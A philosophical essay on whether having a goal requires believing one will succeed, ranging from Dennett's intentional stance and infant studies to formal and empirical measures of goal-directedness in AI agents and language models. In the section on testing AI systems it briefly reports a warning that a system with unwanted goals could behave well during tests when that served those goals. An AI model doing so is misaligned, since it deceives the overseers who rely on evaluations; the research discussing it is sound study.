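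None of these dispositions includes a belief that she will succeed. A cognitivist may object that an intention should also give a person something to take for granted in her other plans. Núñez answers, much as Brunero did with the golfer's spare ball, that someone who is 99 per cent sure of walking to work before the rain starts may still carry an umbrella rather than take that for granted. If the cognitivist prefers to reserve the word "intention" for cases that include a belief, Núñez is willing to call the others practical commitments, since he thinks the psychological structure is the same.

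A person can be committed in this way with very little confidence of success. Núñez can intend to beat a much better chess player if winning matters enough to him. Someone who has never considered her chances also seems able to have all the dispositions, as long as she has some beliefs about how to reach her goal, because without them she would have nothing to adjust when things went badly.

Núñez finds it plausible, however, that a person can't intend an end if she believes she can't affect how likely it is. Someone who wants a sunny day but knows he can't influence the weather has no means to take and no conflicting plans to avoid, so the sunshine can't guide him as a goal.

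This need not exclude the woman who is certain that the man drowned. Unlike the man who wants sunshine, she knows what would help if she were mistaken, and she could be ready to do it. A night watchman may be sure that nobody will ever rob his warehouse and still be ready to call the police. If her readiness is like his, finding the man can shape what she does on Saturday, even though she believes that nothing she does will bring it about.

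## Attributing goals by the intentional stance

Someone who has only watched the searcher from across the street can predict much of what she will do. If a hostel for homeless men opens near the railway station, she'll probably go there with her photograph. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes how people make such predictions and argues that being predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs and desires.

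Dennett contrasts this method with two others. A chemist who predicts what a substance will do from its composition and the laws of physics takes the physical stance. Someone who sets an alarm clock takes the design stance, because she assumes that it will ring when it is set to ring and needn't know whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Nobody knows enough about the searcher's brain to predict her Saturdays by either method. With the intentional stance, an onlooker proceeds as follows:

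1. He treats her as a rational agent.
2. He works out what she ought to believe, given her place in the world and her purpose.
3. He works out what she ought to want, on the same basis.
4. He predicts that she will act to further her goals in the light of her beliefs.

Dennett gives rules for filling in the middle steps. By default, the onlooker assumes she believes every truth that matters to her interests and that her experience has let her learn. If she has walked past the new hostel, she knows it is there. He can also attribute false beliefs to her, but he must explain how she came by each one, and the explanation will consist mostly of true beliefs, such as that a usually reliable friend told her so. By default, he assumes she wants such things as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, along with whatever she thinks is a good means to what she already wants. He must explain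 more unusual desires too, and can use her posters to explain hers. He starts with a strict standard of rationality, assuming that she believes everything her beliefs imply and never contradicts herself, and lowers it when he has to.

The predictions are usually rough. A chess player typically has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen reasonable ones, so an opponent who can't predict the exact move can still rule out most of the legal ones. Similarly, the onlooker can predict that the searcher will visit the hostel without knowing whom she will speak to first.

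On Dennett's view, a person believes something if that belief is part of the most predictive interpretation of her behaviour. So if the most predictive interpretation of the searcher's behaviour includes the goal of finding the man but no belief that she will find him, she has the goal without the belief.

### Which beliefs the predictions need

The onlooker can't predict what the searcher will do from her desire alone. If he knows only that she wants to find the man, he can't tell whether she will show people photographs, consult a medium or wait at home by the telephone. He also has to attribute to her beliefs about what leads to what. Different combinations of goals and beliefs can explain the same action. If she shows photographs to strangers, she might want to find the man and think that strangers may recognise him, or she might want people to think her loyal and believe that they will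 if they see her searching.

Dennett's discussion of a thermostat suggests that an onlooker who attributes a goal to something need not also attribute a belief that it will succeed. "Going along with the gag", he allows the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, including that the room is too cold, that the boiler is off, and that if it wants the room warmer it should turn the boiler on. The last is a belief about means. He doesn't list a belief that the room will reach the right temperature, and we can predict what the thermostat will do without one.

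Dennett's default rule still gives some reason to attribute an opinion about success. The rule is to attribute all the relevant truths that someone's experience has made available. After three years the searcher has plenty of evidence about her chances, so an onlooker who follows the rule will attribute to her an opinion about them, probably a gloomy one. But the onlooker would also have to attribute an opinion to the woman who has never considered the matter. Dennett admits that the rule leads us to attribute somewhat too much, and he remarks in passing that a person may have no opinion about whether there is milk in the fridge.

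A better argument starts from trade-offs. To predict whether the searcher will still go out when a day's search requires her to give up more, an onlooker needs only the product of her credence in success and the value she puts on it. He can often estimate that product from what she has already given up for the search, without working out her credence and the value separately.

The onlooker must always attribute to her beliefs about which actions would help her find the man. To predict what she will sacrifice, he must also attribute something that functions like a credence in success, though it can be very low. He needs to attribute the belief that she *will* find the man only to predict other things, such as whether she'll keep the man's room ready.

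### Goals without beliefs

Some psychologists think that people begin life with a simpler method, in which they attribute goals without attributing beliefs. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment based on the fact that infants look longer at what they don't expect. The researchers repeatedly showed infants an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle. When the infants had lost interest, the researchers removed the barrier and showed them two new animations. In one, the small circle made the same jump, although nothing was in its way. In the other, it went straight to the large circle.

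The infants looked longer at the jump than at the straight path, even though the straight path was new to them. If they had learned only how the circle moves, the straight path should have surprised them more. They seem to have taken the circle to be heading for the other circle by the shortest available route, so they expected the straight path once the barrier was gone. A control group had watched the same jump with the barrier placed where it blocked nothing, and those infants didn't look longer at the jump in the test. So jumps being more fun to watch can't explain the first group's reaction.

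György Gergely and Gergely Csibra later called this way of understanding actions the teleological stance. An infant who takes it expects an action to be an efficient way of reaching an end state in the physical situation, and doesn't have to think about anybody's mind. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) illustrates the difference with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing only by where it leads, while "It wanted to be on the other side" explains it by what the chicken wanted. According to this hypothesis, children learn to explain actions in the second way after the first, which nine-month-olds can already use.

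The 1995 experiment doesn't show which method infants use, because the circle has no mistaken beliefs. The circle acts as if there is a barrier only when there is one, so infants will expect the same thing whether they consider only the barrier or what the circle believes about it. To tell the two methods apart, experimenters need an agent who is wrong about her situation, such as someone who didn't see that her toy had been moved. Beier and Carey (2013) hold that infants under two can represent epistemic states, which include knowledge and belief. Zawidzki disagrees, and argues that infants who pass non-verbal tests of this kind use an enhanced version of the teleological stance and don't attribute beliefs.

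Even if Zawidzki is right, this is a fact about how infants attribute goals. They might recognise goals without thinking of beliefs even though everything that has goals also has beliefs, just as a child can recognise a whale without knowing that it breathes air. However, the experiments do make it hard to maintain that the idea of a goal contains the idea of expecting to reach it, if people can master the first so much earlier than the second.

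The teleological stance also works badly in some of the cases that matter here. Suppose the onlooker knows that the man is living in Lisbon. Showing his photograph at a railway station in another country is then a very inefficient way to find him, so an onlooker who considers only the facts has no reason to think that the searcher is trying to find him. To work out her goal, the onlooker has to notice that she doesn't know the man is in Lisbon. If the man drowned, nothing she could do would be an efficient way to find him, and the onlooker must either consider her beliefs or look for another goal.

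### When the movement seems to be the goal

In *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, Schachner and Carey (2013) studied what people conclude when no outcome seems to explain someone's actions. They noted that dances and rituals don't fit the usual account of how observers infer goals, since a dancer who slides left, slides right and jumps isn't taking an efficient route to anywhere. They suggested that in such cases observers treat the movements themselves as the goal.

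In their first experiment, 128 adults watched an animated character called Tim jump, move to one side, come back, jump again and move to the other side. For 26 of them, the scene contained coloured balls and boxes, and Tim seemed to be putting each ball into the box of the same colour. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space. All of them then said what Tim's intention was, watched him make one more move, and said whether they had expected it. The researchers arranged the last ball so that sorting it correctly would break the left-right pattern. Someone who thought Tim was sorting balls should therefore expect him to break the pattern, and someone who thought he was simply moving in that pattern should expect him to continue it.

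Across three experiments, people took the movements to be the goal only when the movements looked intentional and weren't an efficient way of achieving anything else. Schachner and Carey explain this in terms of probability. There are an enormous number of possible movements, and somebody could have any of them as a goal, so each one is very unlikely in advance. Suppose that an observer starts out giving a probability of 0.1 to Tim's sorting balls and 0.0005 to his having this particular sequence of steps as his goal. If he were sorting balls, he would move like this half the time, and if the steps were his goal, he would always move like this. To compare the two explanations, the observer multiplies:

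- sorting balls: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05
- making these movements: 0.0005 × 1 = 0.0005

Sorting is 100 times as probable an explanation as the movements. But if there are no balls, sorting is ruled out, and the movements can become the most probable explanation despite their low initial probability, because no other explanation predicts what the observer saw.

This may be how a neighbour comes to think that the searcher walks for the sake of walking. If he knows that the man is dead and that she knows it too, he can't see her walks as an efficient way to find him, so he classes them with rituals. However, Tim never said what he was trying to do. When Sabrina, the physicist, announced that she would solve a proof she thought impossible, most people were willing to say that she intended to solve it. The searcher's posters are a similar announcement. An observer can sensibly guess that a silent stranger's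 goal is the movement itself, but he should give up that guess if she tells him what she is looking for, unless he has reason to doubt her.

### A mathematical version of the stance

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, express the idea behind Dennett's procedure mathematically. They begin with a system that receives inputs and produces outputs one step at a time, possibly with some randomness. They use the term "policy" for the system's complete pattern of behaviour, including how it would respond to inputs it never receives. A policy does not describe what happens inside the system.

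To interpret the system as an agent, an observer proposes a "teleo-environment", which is a description of a world. At each step, this world takes the system's action and returns what the system senses, along with a signal of either "success" or "nothing" that the system doesn't sense. A teleo-environment therefore combines the beliefs and the goal that the observer attributes to the system. It needn't resemble the world that the system is actually in.

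The observer may attribute a teleo-environment *ε* to a system with policy *π* if no other policy would do better in it. If *S*(*π*, *ε*) is the probability that success occurs at least once, the condition is that

*S*(*π*′, *ε*) ≤ *S*(*π*, *ε*) for every policy *π*′.

Suppose the searcher walks in the north of the city on each of 50 Saturdays. An observer proposes that she wants to find the man, and believes that she has a 1 per cent chance of meeting him each time she goes north and no chance anywhere else. By these beliefs, going north every time gives her a probability of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.39, of finding him at least once. Any other plan gives her less, so the observer may make this attribution. He may also attribute to her the same goal and a belief that the chance each Saturday is one in 10,000, although her probability of success over the 50 Saturdays is then only about 0.005.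 The definition requires only that her plan be the best available by the beliefs he attributes to her, even if it is very unlikely to succeed.

McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one interpretation as an agent in this sense, though it may be trivial. They also show that a policy is the only best one for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it involves no randomness. In that case, someone who knew the attributed beliefs and goal could work out exactly what the system will do.

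Randomness rules a policy out because a random policy is a mixture of others. If a system tosses a coin to decide between going north and going south, its chance of success is the average of the two plans' chances. If one plan is better, always following it would work better than tossing the coin, and if they are equally good, the mixture is only one of several policies that tie for best.

The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that every deterministic policy qualifies. The proof uses a teleo-environment built to fit the policy. As long as the system does exactly what the policy would do, it has a 3/4 chance of success at every step. Once it does anything else, success never occurs again. A system that always follows the policy will succeed at some point with probability 1. One that first departs from it at the third step has had three chances, so its probability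 of success is 1 − (1/4)³, or 63/64. The policy is the unique best one because only a system that always follows it succeeds with probability 1.

These results hold when the comparison is with every possible policy, but they can fail for systems with limited abilities. In a version of a well-known puzzle, a driver with no memory has to leave a motorway at the second of many identical exits. She can't count exits, so she can only choose a fixed probability *p* of leaving at each one. She reaches her destination with probability (1 − *p*) × *p*, which is highest when *p* is 1/2, so her unique best policy is to toss a coin at each exit.

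### Acting as if one hasn't succeeded yet

Since the system can't sense the success signal, it may have succeeded already without knowing it. McGregor and colleagues give an example in which this matters. On the first step, an agent has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding and entering environment X. Otherwise it enters environment Y without succeeding. It can't tell X from Y, but action A would bring a second success in X, while action B would bring its first success in Y.

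| Second action | In X (probability 0.9) | In Y (probability 0.1) | Chance of a success on this step | Chance of at least one success overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Succeeds again | Fails | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | Fails, having succeeded before | Succeeds for the first time | 0.1 | 1 |

The agent's goal is to succeed at least once, so it should choose B. It is probably not in environment Y and has probably succeeded already, in which case its choice now makes no difference. It should therefore act as if it were certainly in Y.

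People reason like this too. Suppose that on Friday night the police tell the searcher that a man has walked into a station in another town and is 90 per cent likely to be the one she is looking for, but they can't confirm it until Monday. She loses little by searching on Saturday if it is him, and the search may help find him if it isn't. So she goes out and shows his photograph just as she would have if the police hadn't called.

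An onlooker who didn't know about the call could perfectly predict what she does on Saturday by supposing she is certain that the man is still missing, although her credence in that is only 0.1. McGregor and colleagues show that such an interpretation always remains available as time passes. The onlooker can update the beliefs he attributes by Bayes' rule, provided he treats the agent as having learned at each step that it hasn't succeeded yet. They call this value-laden filtering, because the goal affects how the attributed beliefs change. They also show that he can explain the same behaviour with a different teleo-environment in which success can occur only once. The attributed beliefs then change in the ordinary way, and the agent goes on thinking that it is probably in X. The behaviour favours neither interpretation, although they differ completely in how likely the agent thinks it is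 that it has succeeded.

### When no action makes a difference

The woman who believes that the man drowned, and that nobody could find him now, is a problem for this kind of explanation. The argument below is an inference from McGregor and colleagues' definition, not one of their theorems. Suppose an observer attributes to her the goal of finding the man and the belief that the probability of finding him is zero whatever she does. The companion paper calls a teleo-environment in which success never occurs the "doom" environment.

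1. An observer may attribute a teleo-environment to a system if no other policy would have a higher probability of success in it.
2. In the doom environment, every policy has a success probability of 0.
3. So no policy has a higher probability of success than any other.
4. So an observer may attribute the doom environment to any system at all.

The observer can therefore say that the woman wants to find the man and thinks it impossible. This attribution is consistent with her going out every Saturday, but it doesn't explain why she does, because it would be equally consistent with anything else she could have done, such as staying at home.

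Policies can also tie when her credence in success is above zero. If the observer supposes she thinks the man has a 50 per cent chance of turning up whatever she does, every policy ties again. To explain her search by her wish to find him, the observer has to suppose she thinks some actions would make success more likely than others would. This condition, like the one Núñez found plausible for intentions, concerns the difference her actions make, and a very small difference is enough to meet it.

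Attributing a goal to an agent can also fail to explain its behavior if the agent is certain of success. The companion paper proves that if a teleo-environment has a single best policy, the agent can never be certain that it has already succeeded. An agent with that certainty could do anything from then on without lowering its chances, so more than one policy would be best.

The inference leaves open whether someone can pursue an end she believes impossible. It is compatible with the woman having the end of finding the man, provided that this end and her credences alone do not explain her behaviour. She may have other reasons to adopt a plan for finding him, as in Ludwig's cases, but a teleo-environment cannot include them because it contains only one kind of success. An observer could explain why she goes out by adding keeping faith with the man as a second kind of success. He would then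 still have to determine whether finding the man is one of her ends.

A teleo-environment also leaves out much of what the searcher thinks. McGregor and colleagues point out that someone can believe that there are seven biscuits in a jar without believing that the number of biscuits squared is 49, though both beliefs describe the same state of the jar. Their framework treats the two alike. A more serious omission in her case is what would happen if she were wrong. The mathematics specifies how a world continues only after events with positive probability, so if seeing the man has probability zero, the teleo-environment contains nothing about what would follow from seeing him. But she knows what she would do if she saw him, and she may plan her route by asking where he would be if he had struggled ashore. Those thoughts could connect her walks to finding him even though her credences don't.

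An observer who wants to predict her will probably treat her as if she gave success one chance in a million. Some routes are then better than others, and he can work out which she'll take. His predictions may be accurate, but that doesn't prove that she has even this much hope. As the police call example showed, an onlooker can predict someone's actions very well while being wrong about her credences.

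### Do goals come too cheap?

Dennett raises the objection that if every system can be interpreted as having beliefs and desires, so can a lectern. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all else to stay there. A rational agent with those attitudes would stay put, as the lectern does. If correct predictions were enough for having a goal, lecterns would have goals, and it would be unremarkable for someone to have a goal without believing in its success.

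Dennett replies that we learn nothing from the prediction, because we already knew that the lectern would stay where it was and picked its beliefs and desires to match. We do use the stance to learn things about people, animals and chess computers that we couldn't in practice find out otherwise.

He develops this reply in *Real Patterns* (1991), where he proposes that a pattern really exists in some data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item. One could record a year of the searcher's Saturdays by listing every street she walked and everyone she spoke to. One could also write that she is looking for the man in the photograph, that she starts with the districts she hasn't covered, and that she had flu on two Saturdays. The second description leaves out some detail, but it is far shorter and also covers next Saturday. Attributing desires to the lectern doesn't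 shorten its description, because "it stays put" is already shorter.

The teleo-environment that McGregor and colleagues use in their proof fails the same standard. Suppose that a deterministic system receives one of two inputs at each step. A list of everything it might do over ten steps needs one entry for its first action, two for its second, four for its third and so on, for a total of 1,023. The teleo-environment built to fit the system has to contain the same 1,023 entries, since any departure from them counts as failure, and it also needs a rule about success, so it is longer than the list it was meant to explain. McGregor and colleagues themselves say that such an attribution will rarely if ever be a fruitful explanation, and that their framework doesn't yet include Dennett's idea that the stance is more productive with some systems than with others.

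Dennett holds that we choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that how well it would work if we took it is an objective matter. A critic may object that the predictive gain depends on how much the observer knows. Robert Nozick suggested that Martians with a complete grasp of physics might gain nothing by thinking about what we want, just as an engineer gains nothing by thinking about what a thermostat wants. It seems to follow that we have goals from our own point of view but not from theirs. Dennett answers with a stockbroker who orders 500 shares in General Motors. The Martians can predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But if they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern in what they observe.

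This reply still commits Dennett to attributing goals to thermostats. He accepts this, saying that they differ from us only in degree, though enormously. Jonathan Bennett, who broadly agrees with Dennett, would rather exclude them. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he proposes a "unity condition", under which we may legitimately attribute thoughts and wants only when doing so brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A thermostat arguably fails this condition because one simple mechanism already connects everything it does. The searcher easily meets it, since a telephone call to a hospital, a poster at the station, a walk through the rain and a refused job have little in common except that she is trying to find someone.

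We can test attributions of belief in the same way. Attributing a belief in success to the confident searcher explains both her walks and the room she keeps ready, but attributing it to the doubter would only produce false predictions. If the third woman has never considered her chances, assigning her a credence adds no predictive power, just as attributing desires to the lectern adds none, unless the credence helps us predict what she would give up to keep searching.

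By this standard, the woman who is certain that the man drowned can also have the goal of finding him. An onlooker who attributed that goal to her would expect her to pay for the aged photograph and to move her search whenever somebody reported a sighting, while one who thought she only wanted to walk the old streets would not. It is less clear what she believes on the best interpretation. The onlooker can suppose that she gives herself a tiny chance of success and is mistaken or insincere when she denies it, or he can take her at her word and suppose that she is not perfectly rational. If the two interpretations predict her behavior equally well, Dennett would say that there may be no fact about which is right. A stricter realist would say that she either gives herself a chance or doesn't, even if the onlooker can't tell which by watching her.

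## Attributing goals to agents whose inner states are unclear

The searcher can at least tell an onlooker what she thinks of her chances. A rat can't. A language model can, but its answer may have little to do with whatever produces its actions. People who study such agents have to infer what they are pursuing, and it is easy to go wrong in this way:

1. We looked for a credence in success in this system and found none.
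2. So it has no credence in success.
3. So its credence in success is zero.
4. So it isn't pursuing the goal.

An observer who infers that a system has a credence of zero because it has no credence at all makes the same mistake as the searcher's critic. Even a credence of zero would show that the system lacks the goal only if goals require some hope of success, and philosophers disagree about that. It would be just as hasty to argue that because the system is plainly pursuing the goal, it must have a hidden credence.

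The observer also assumes that a credence would have been found if there had been one. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) give good reason to be cautious about this assumption. They trained small programs called probes to work out, from a language model's internal activity, what was in each square of a grid the model was crossing. On grids 11 squares wide, a probe that could pick up only linear patterns was right about 39 per cent of the time, and a more flexible one about 76 per cent. Someone with only the simpler probe might have concluded that the model kept hardly any record of the grid.

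### Four tests

Suppose an AI system is editing a faulty program, apparently to make it pass a set of automatic checks. An experimenter can test the system in four ways, which also work on a rat with a lever. She can make passing worthless by cancelling the project. She can arrange for the checks to pass or fail regardless of the edits. She can give the system evidence that no edit could work, such as two checks that contradict each other. Or she can let the program pass and see what the system does next.

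| Test | If the behaviour changes | If the behaviour stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Make the outcome worthless | The agent was probably acting for that outcome. Its credence in success may have been high, low or missing. | It may be acting from habit, have another goal, or not have noticed. This doesn't tell us its credence. |
| Break the link between act and outcome | It was probably acting to bring the outcome about, and it responds to the difference its action makes. It may still think the outcome likely. | It may be acting from habit, value the action itself, or not have learned that the link is gone. |
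| Give evidence that success is impossible | Its chances matter to what it does, so it was probably acting for the outcome. It may have had no credence until the evidence arrived. | It may be devoted, be acting from habit, or not have understood. It may have zero credence, or none, and still have the goal. |
| Let it succeed | The outcome was probably its goal, or a step towards it. Surprise would suggest that its credence had been low. | It may not know that it has succeeded, or its goal may be the activity or something further on. |

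If the experimenter types that the project is over, a language model, unlike a rat, may stop because it treats her message as an order. It would be better to let the model find the news in the files it is reading. Even if it then stops, its goal may always have been to do what its owner wanted, with the checks as a means to that.

Breaking the usual link between an action and its result can cast doubt on what looks like an obvious case of pursuing a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) cites Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson's view that only strict laboratory tests can show that an animal acts intentionally, and that approaching food doesn't. In 1986, Wayne Hershberger put chicks in front of a food cup that moved away twice as fast as they approached it, and came towards them twice as fast as they retreated. They could reach the food only by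 walking away, but they mostly kept chasing it. Perhaps the sight of food makes chicks run forwards, or perhaps they wanted the food and couldn't learn such a strange rule.

Arghal and colleagues did something similar with the language model. When a locked door stood between the model and the square it had to reach, it always picked up the key. When they removed the door, making the key useless, it picked up the key in only 17 per cent of attempts. So it was mostly fetching the key to reach the square. But the useless key still influenced its moves, because 75 per cent of its mistaken moves on the grids without a door took it towards the key. The researchers guess that the model had learned from its training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, its moves towards a useless key are rather like a rat's habitual pressing.

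An agent's response to evidence that success is impossible is harder to interpret, because very different agents carry on despite it. A greylag goose that sees an egg outside her nest reaches over it with her bill and rolls it back. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen found in the 1930s that if someone takes the egg away after she has started, she often keeps drawing her bill back to the nest. The devoted searcher also carries on despite such evidence, but she changes her route when somebody reports a sighting. An AI system may persist, however low its credence in success, because it loses nothing by trying again.

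Stopping after success is weak evidence of a goal on its own, since a ball also stops at the bottom of a bowl. The evidence is stronger if the agent starts again when the experimenter undoes the success. An AI system that recognises the experiment may be harder to assess. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with unwanted goals could behave well in a test when doing so served those goals.

None of the four tests would show that an agent believes it will succeed. To show that, an experimenter needs to see the agent counting on success in its other plans, as the confident searcher does when she keeps the man's room ready. A system would be doing something similar if it scheduled work for the repaired program before finishing the repair.

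### Failing at a goal and not having it

In the basic version of Arghal and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B received the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time. On grids 7 squares wide, 97.3 per cent of its moves were the best available, compared with 78.7 per cent on grids 15 squares wide and 66.6 per cent on the most maze-like grids. If being goal-directed were the same as performing well, we would have to say that adding walls made the model less goal-directed.

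In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a way to distinguish a system that can't do something from one that doesn't fully use its abilities. They estimate the system's abilities in controlled tasks, work out the best performance those abilities allow, and compare the system's actual performance with it.

Arghal and colleagues instead used their probe to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid at each step, and worked out which moves would be best if that picture were accurate. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. The model may have made these mistakes because its picture of the grid was wrong, rather than because it wasn't heading for the goal. The figure fell to 37.4 per cent in the most maze-like grids.

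Some of these matches must be coincidences, because the model has only four moves to choose from. More awkwardly, its moves usually fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one (about 87 per cent against 82.5 per cent, averaged over the grid sizes). The researchers attribute this to the probe, which blurs the positions of the model and the goal. More of the moves fitted when they allowed several possible positions for each, but this also makes it easier for any move to fit. They also found no simple way to alter the model's moves by editing the activity that the probe reads. So it isn't yet clear that the model uses the grid reconstructed by the probe to choose its moves.

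The probes could also recover part of the route the model was about to take and roughly how many moves it would make, which is evidence of a plan. But estimating that the goal is 12 moves away isn't the same as having a credence that one will reach it. Similarly, a searcher can know how many streets she has left without having a view about whether the man is on any of them.

### Putting a number on it

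Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's choice of stance into a calculation. They consider a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. If it is a "device", it reacts only to what is in front of it and to its own last move. If it is an "agent", it heads for one of the balloons and usually, though not always, takes a best step towards it. Let *D* be the probability that the device hypotheses together give to the moves it made, and *A* the probability that the agent hypotheses give to them. If the two kinds of explanation start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

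*P*(agent, given the moves) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

When the triangle ran in circles, the probability that it was an agent was almost 0. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured an agent over a device by about 940 to 1. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, the odds rose to about 98,000 to 1, because the balloon was hard to reach and a device would have been unlikely to get there at all. The method can therefore be used to attribute a goal even to an agent that pursues it clumsily.

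The method can also miss a goal because the observer hasn't considered the right one. In another run, the triangle set off for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device explanation came out far more probable when the only alternative was an agent with a fixed goal, but far less probable once Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that switch goals.

In these experiments, every agent hypothesis also assumes that the triangle knows the layout of the grid and that it can reach the balloons. A high probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore no evidence about how likely the triangle thinks success is.

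MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, which goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. They don't assume that a mouse that wants cheese always goes the right way. They consider every level of success, from always going the wrong way to always going the right way, and keep the one that best predicts what this mouse does, which here gives a probability of 0.8 to the correct choice. The score is the average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual choices, minus the logarithm of what guessing would give them:

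0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. The score doesn't fully separate goals from competence, since a mouse with a blocked nose might get 0.19 despite wanting the cheese as much as any other.

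MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect. If the man drowned, nothing the searcher does affects whether she finds him. She therefore scores 0 for the goal of finding him, even if she is confident that he is alive, because the score depends on the actual situation rather than her beliefs about it. MacDermott and colleagues say that the measure should be read as the evidence that certain variables provide about goal-directedness, and that a lack of evidence needn't mean a lack of goal-directedness, so her score doesn't show that she isn't trying to find him.

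Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to measure goal-directedness from a system's internal activity. They start from the idea that goal-directed systems tend to be good at reaching a few distant rewards, while systems rewarded at every step needn't look far ahead. To imitate this contrast in a language model, they trained versions of LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, correcting some on every fragment of text, some on ten randomly chosen fragments, and some on only one. They then trained a classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which kind of training it had received. The classifier also worked on models trained on a different set of problems, and it placed the ten-fragment models between the other two kinds.

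Xu and Rivera call these results preliminary. The results show that training leaves a recognisable mark, but the mark probably has little to do with goals, because a model corrected once per text doesn't obviously have to plan further ahead than one corrected hundreds of times.

### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no such measure is objective. Their argument runs roughly like this:

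1. To measure goal-directedness, a researcher must first choose a description of the agent, its goal and its surroundings.
2. Different reasonable descriptions lead to different results.
3. Neither the agent's behaviour nor its internal states settle which description is right.
4. So the result shows how well a description fits the agent, and not how goal-directed the agent is in itself.

To support the claim about behaviour, they ask what a mouse wants when it runs to some cheese. It might want this piece or any piece, cheese now or cheese later, or just to stop being hungry. If there is no cheese in the maze, they say, every route is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as looking for cheese. Other agents make goals harder to attribute. When two mice compete for one piece, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and a measure that treats the surroundings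 as random can't capture that.

Examining a system's inner states may not reveal its goal, because different systems can pursue the same goal in different ways, and part of the goal may lie outside the system. A mouse might be looking for cheese while representing only something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard also report research in which mice seemed to keep track of their progress through a task without representing a particular goal. In their own experiment, they trained up to 1,000 very small networks on one of two tasks and tested whether a classifier could tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. But the networks only sorted points into two groups, so the result is weak evidence about systems that act.

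Many researchers would reply that a measure can be useful even if it depends on assumptions. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this, as long as people state the assumptions and use the measure only where those assumptions fit. A stronger reply is that once a researcher has chosen a description, how well it predicts the mouse's behaviour is a fact about the mouse, much as Dennett held. Similarly, the length of a coastline depends on the length of the ruler, but its length by a one-kilometre ruler isn't a matter of opinion.

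Further experiments can also narrow down the goal. An experimenter can find out whether the mouse would run after a new piece of cheese by swapping the pieces. The missing cheese causes less trouble than it seems to, because a mouse looking for cheese probably won't wander at random. It will go where cheese used to be, and if someone puts cheese back, it will eat it. The forum post *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* similarly argues that what matters for AI systems is the range of things a system would do, but that researchers will probably need to know about its structure to determine that range.

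The argument seems right that a single number can't measure how goal-directed something is, but it doesn't follow that whether a mouse wants cheese depends on who is watching.

### Does competent pursuit require prediction?

Someone might grant all this and still think that an agent that is *good* at reaching its goals must be able to predict what will happen, and so must have a credence in success. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove something close to the first half of this. They assume that:

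- the environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can observe fully;
- the agent can get from any state to any other, and always has at least two actions to choose from;
- the probability that an action leads to a given result stays the same over time;
- the agent doesn't act at random;
- the agent is competent at a wide range of goals, including goals with many steps.

An agent is competent at a goal if its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best chance any agent could have, where *δ* is its failure rate. Given these assumptions, anyone who knows what the agent would do for each goal can work out approximately how the environment behaves.

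Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with some fixed probability *p* on each push. An experimenter gives the robot a goal that it can reach in two ways. It can press a red button, after which the door must open at most *k* times in 100 pushes, or a blue button, after which the door must open more than *k* times. A competent robot presses the button that gives it the better chance of success, so it will normally press blue when *k* is 0 and red when *k* is 99. If it switches at around *k* = 30, the experimenter can infer that *p* is about 0.3 without looking inside the robot or touching the door.

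For goals with up to *n* steps, Richens and colleagues show that the error in such an estimate is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

If *p* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.1 for goals of 51 steps and about 0.01 for goals of 5,001 steps. In the paper's experiments, the method also worked fairly well on agents that failed completely at some goals, provided they did well on average.

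Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that can't observe everything and to agents that choose partly at random, if their failure rate is below one half. He also shows that a smaller range of goals is enough. Competence is still essential because, according to *World Models in Pieces* (2026), where an agent isn't competent, a different environment can fit its behaviour just as well as the real one, so the behaviour isn't enough to identify the environment.

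The theorem supports the idea that pursuit requires prediction, but only for agents that can pursue many different goals over many steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next step even if its choices contain no information about the probabilities. The theorem also doesn't apply to a thermostat, because a thermostat has only one goal.

Even if someone can extract a world model from an agent, it doesn't follow that the agent has a credence in its plan's success. The model consists of probabilities about what would follow each action. If a plan has five steps and each works with a probability of 0.8, the chance that the whole plan works is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. But an agent can have the probabilities for the steps without ever having multiplied them together.

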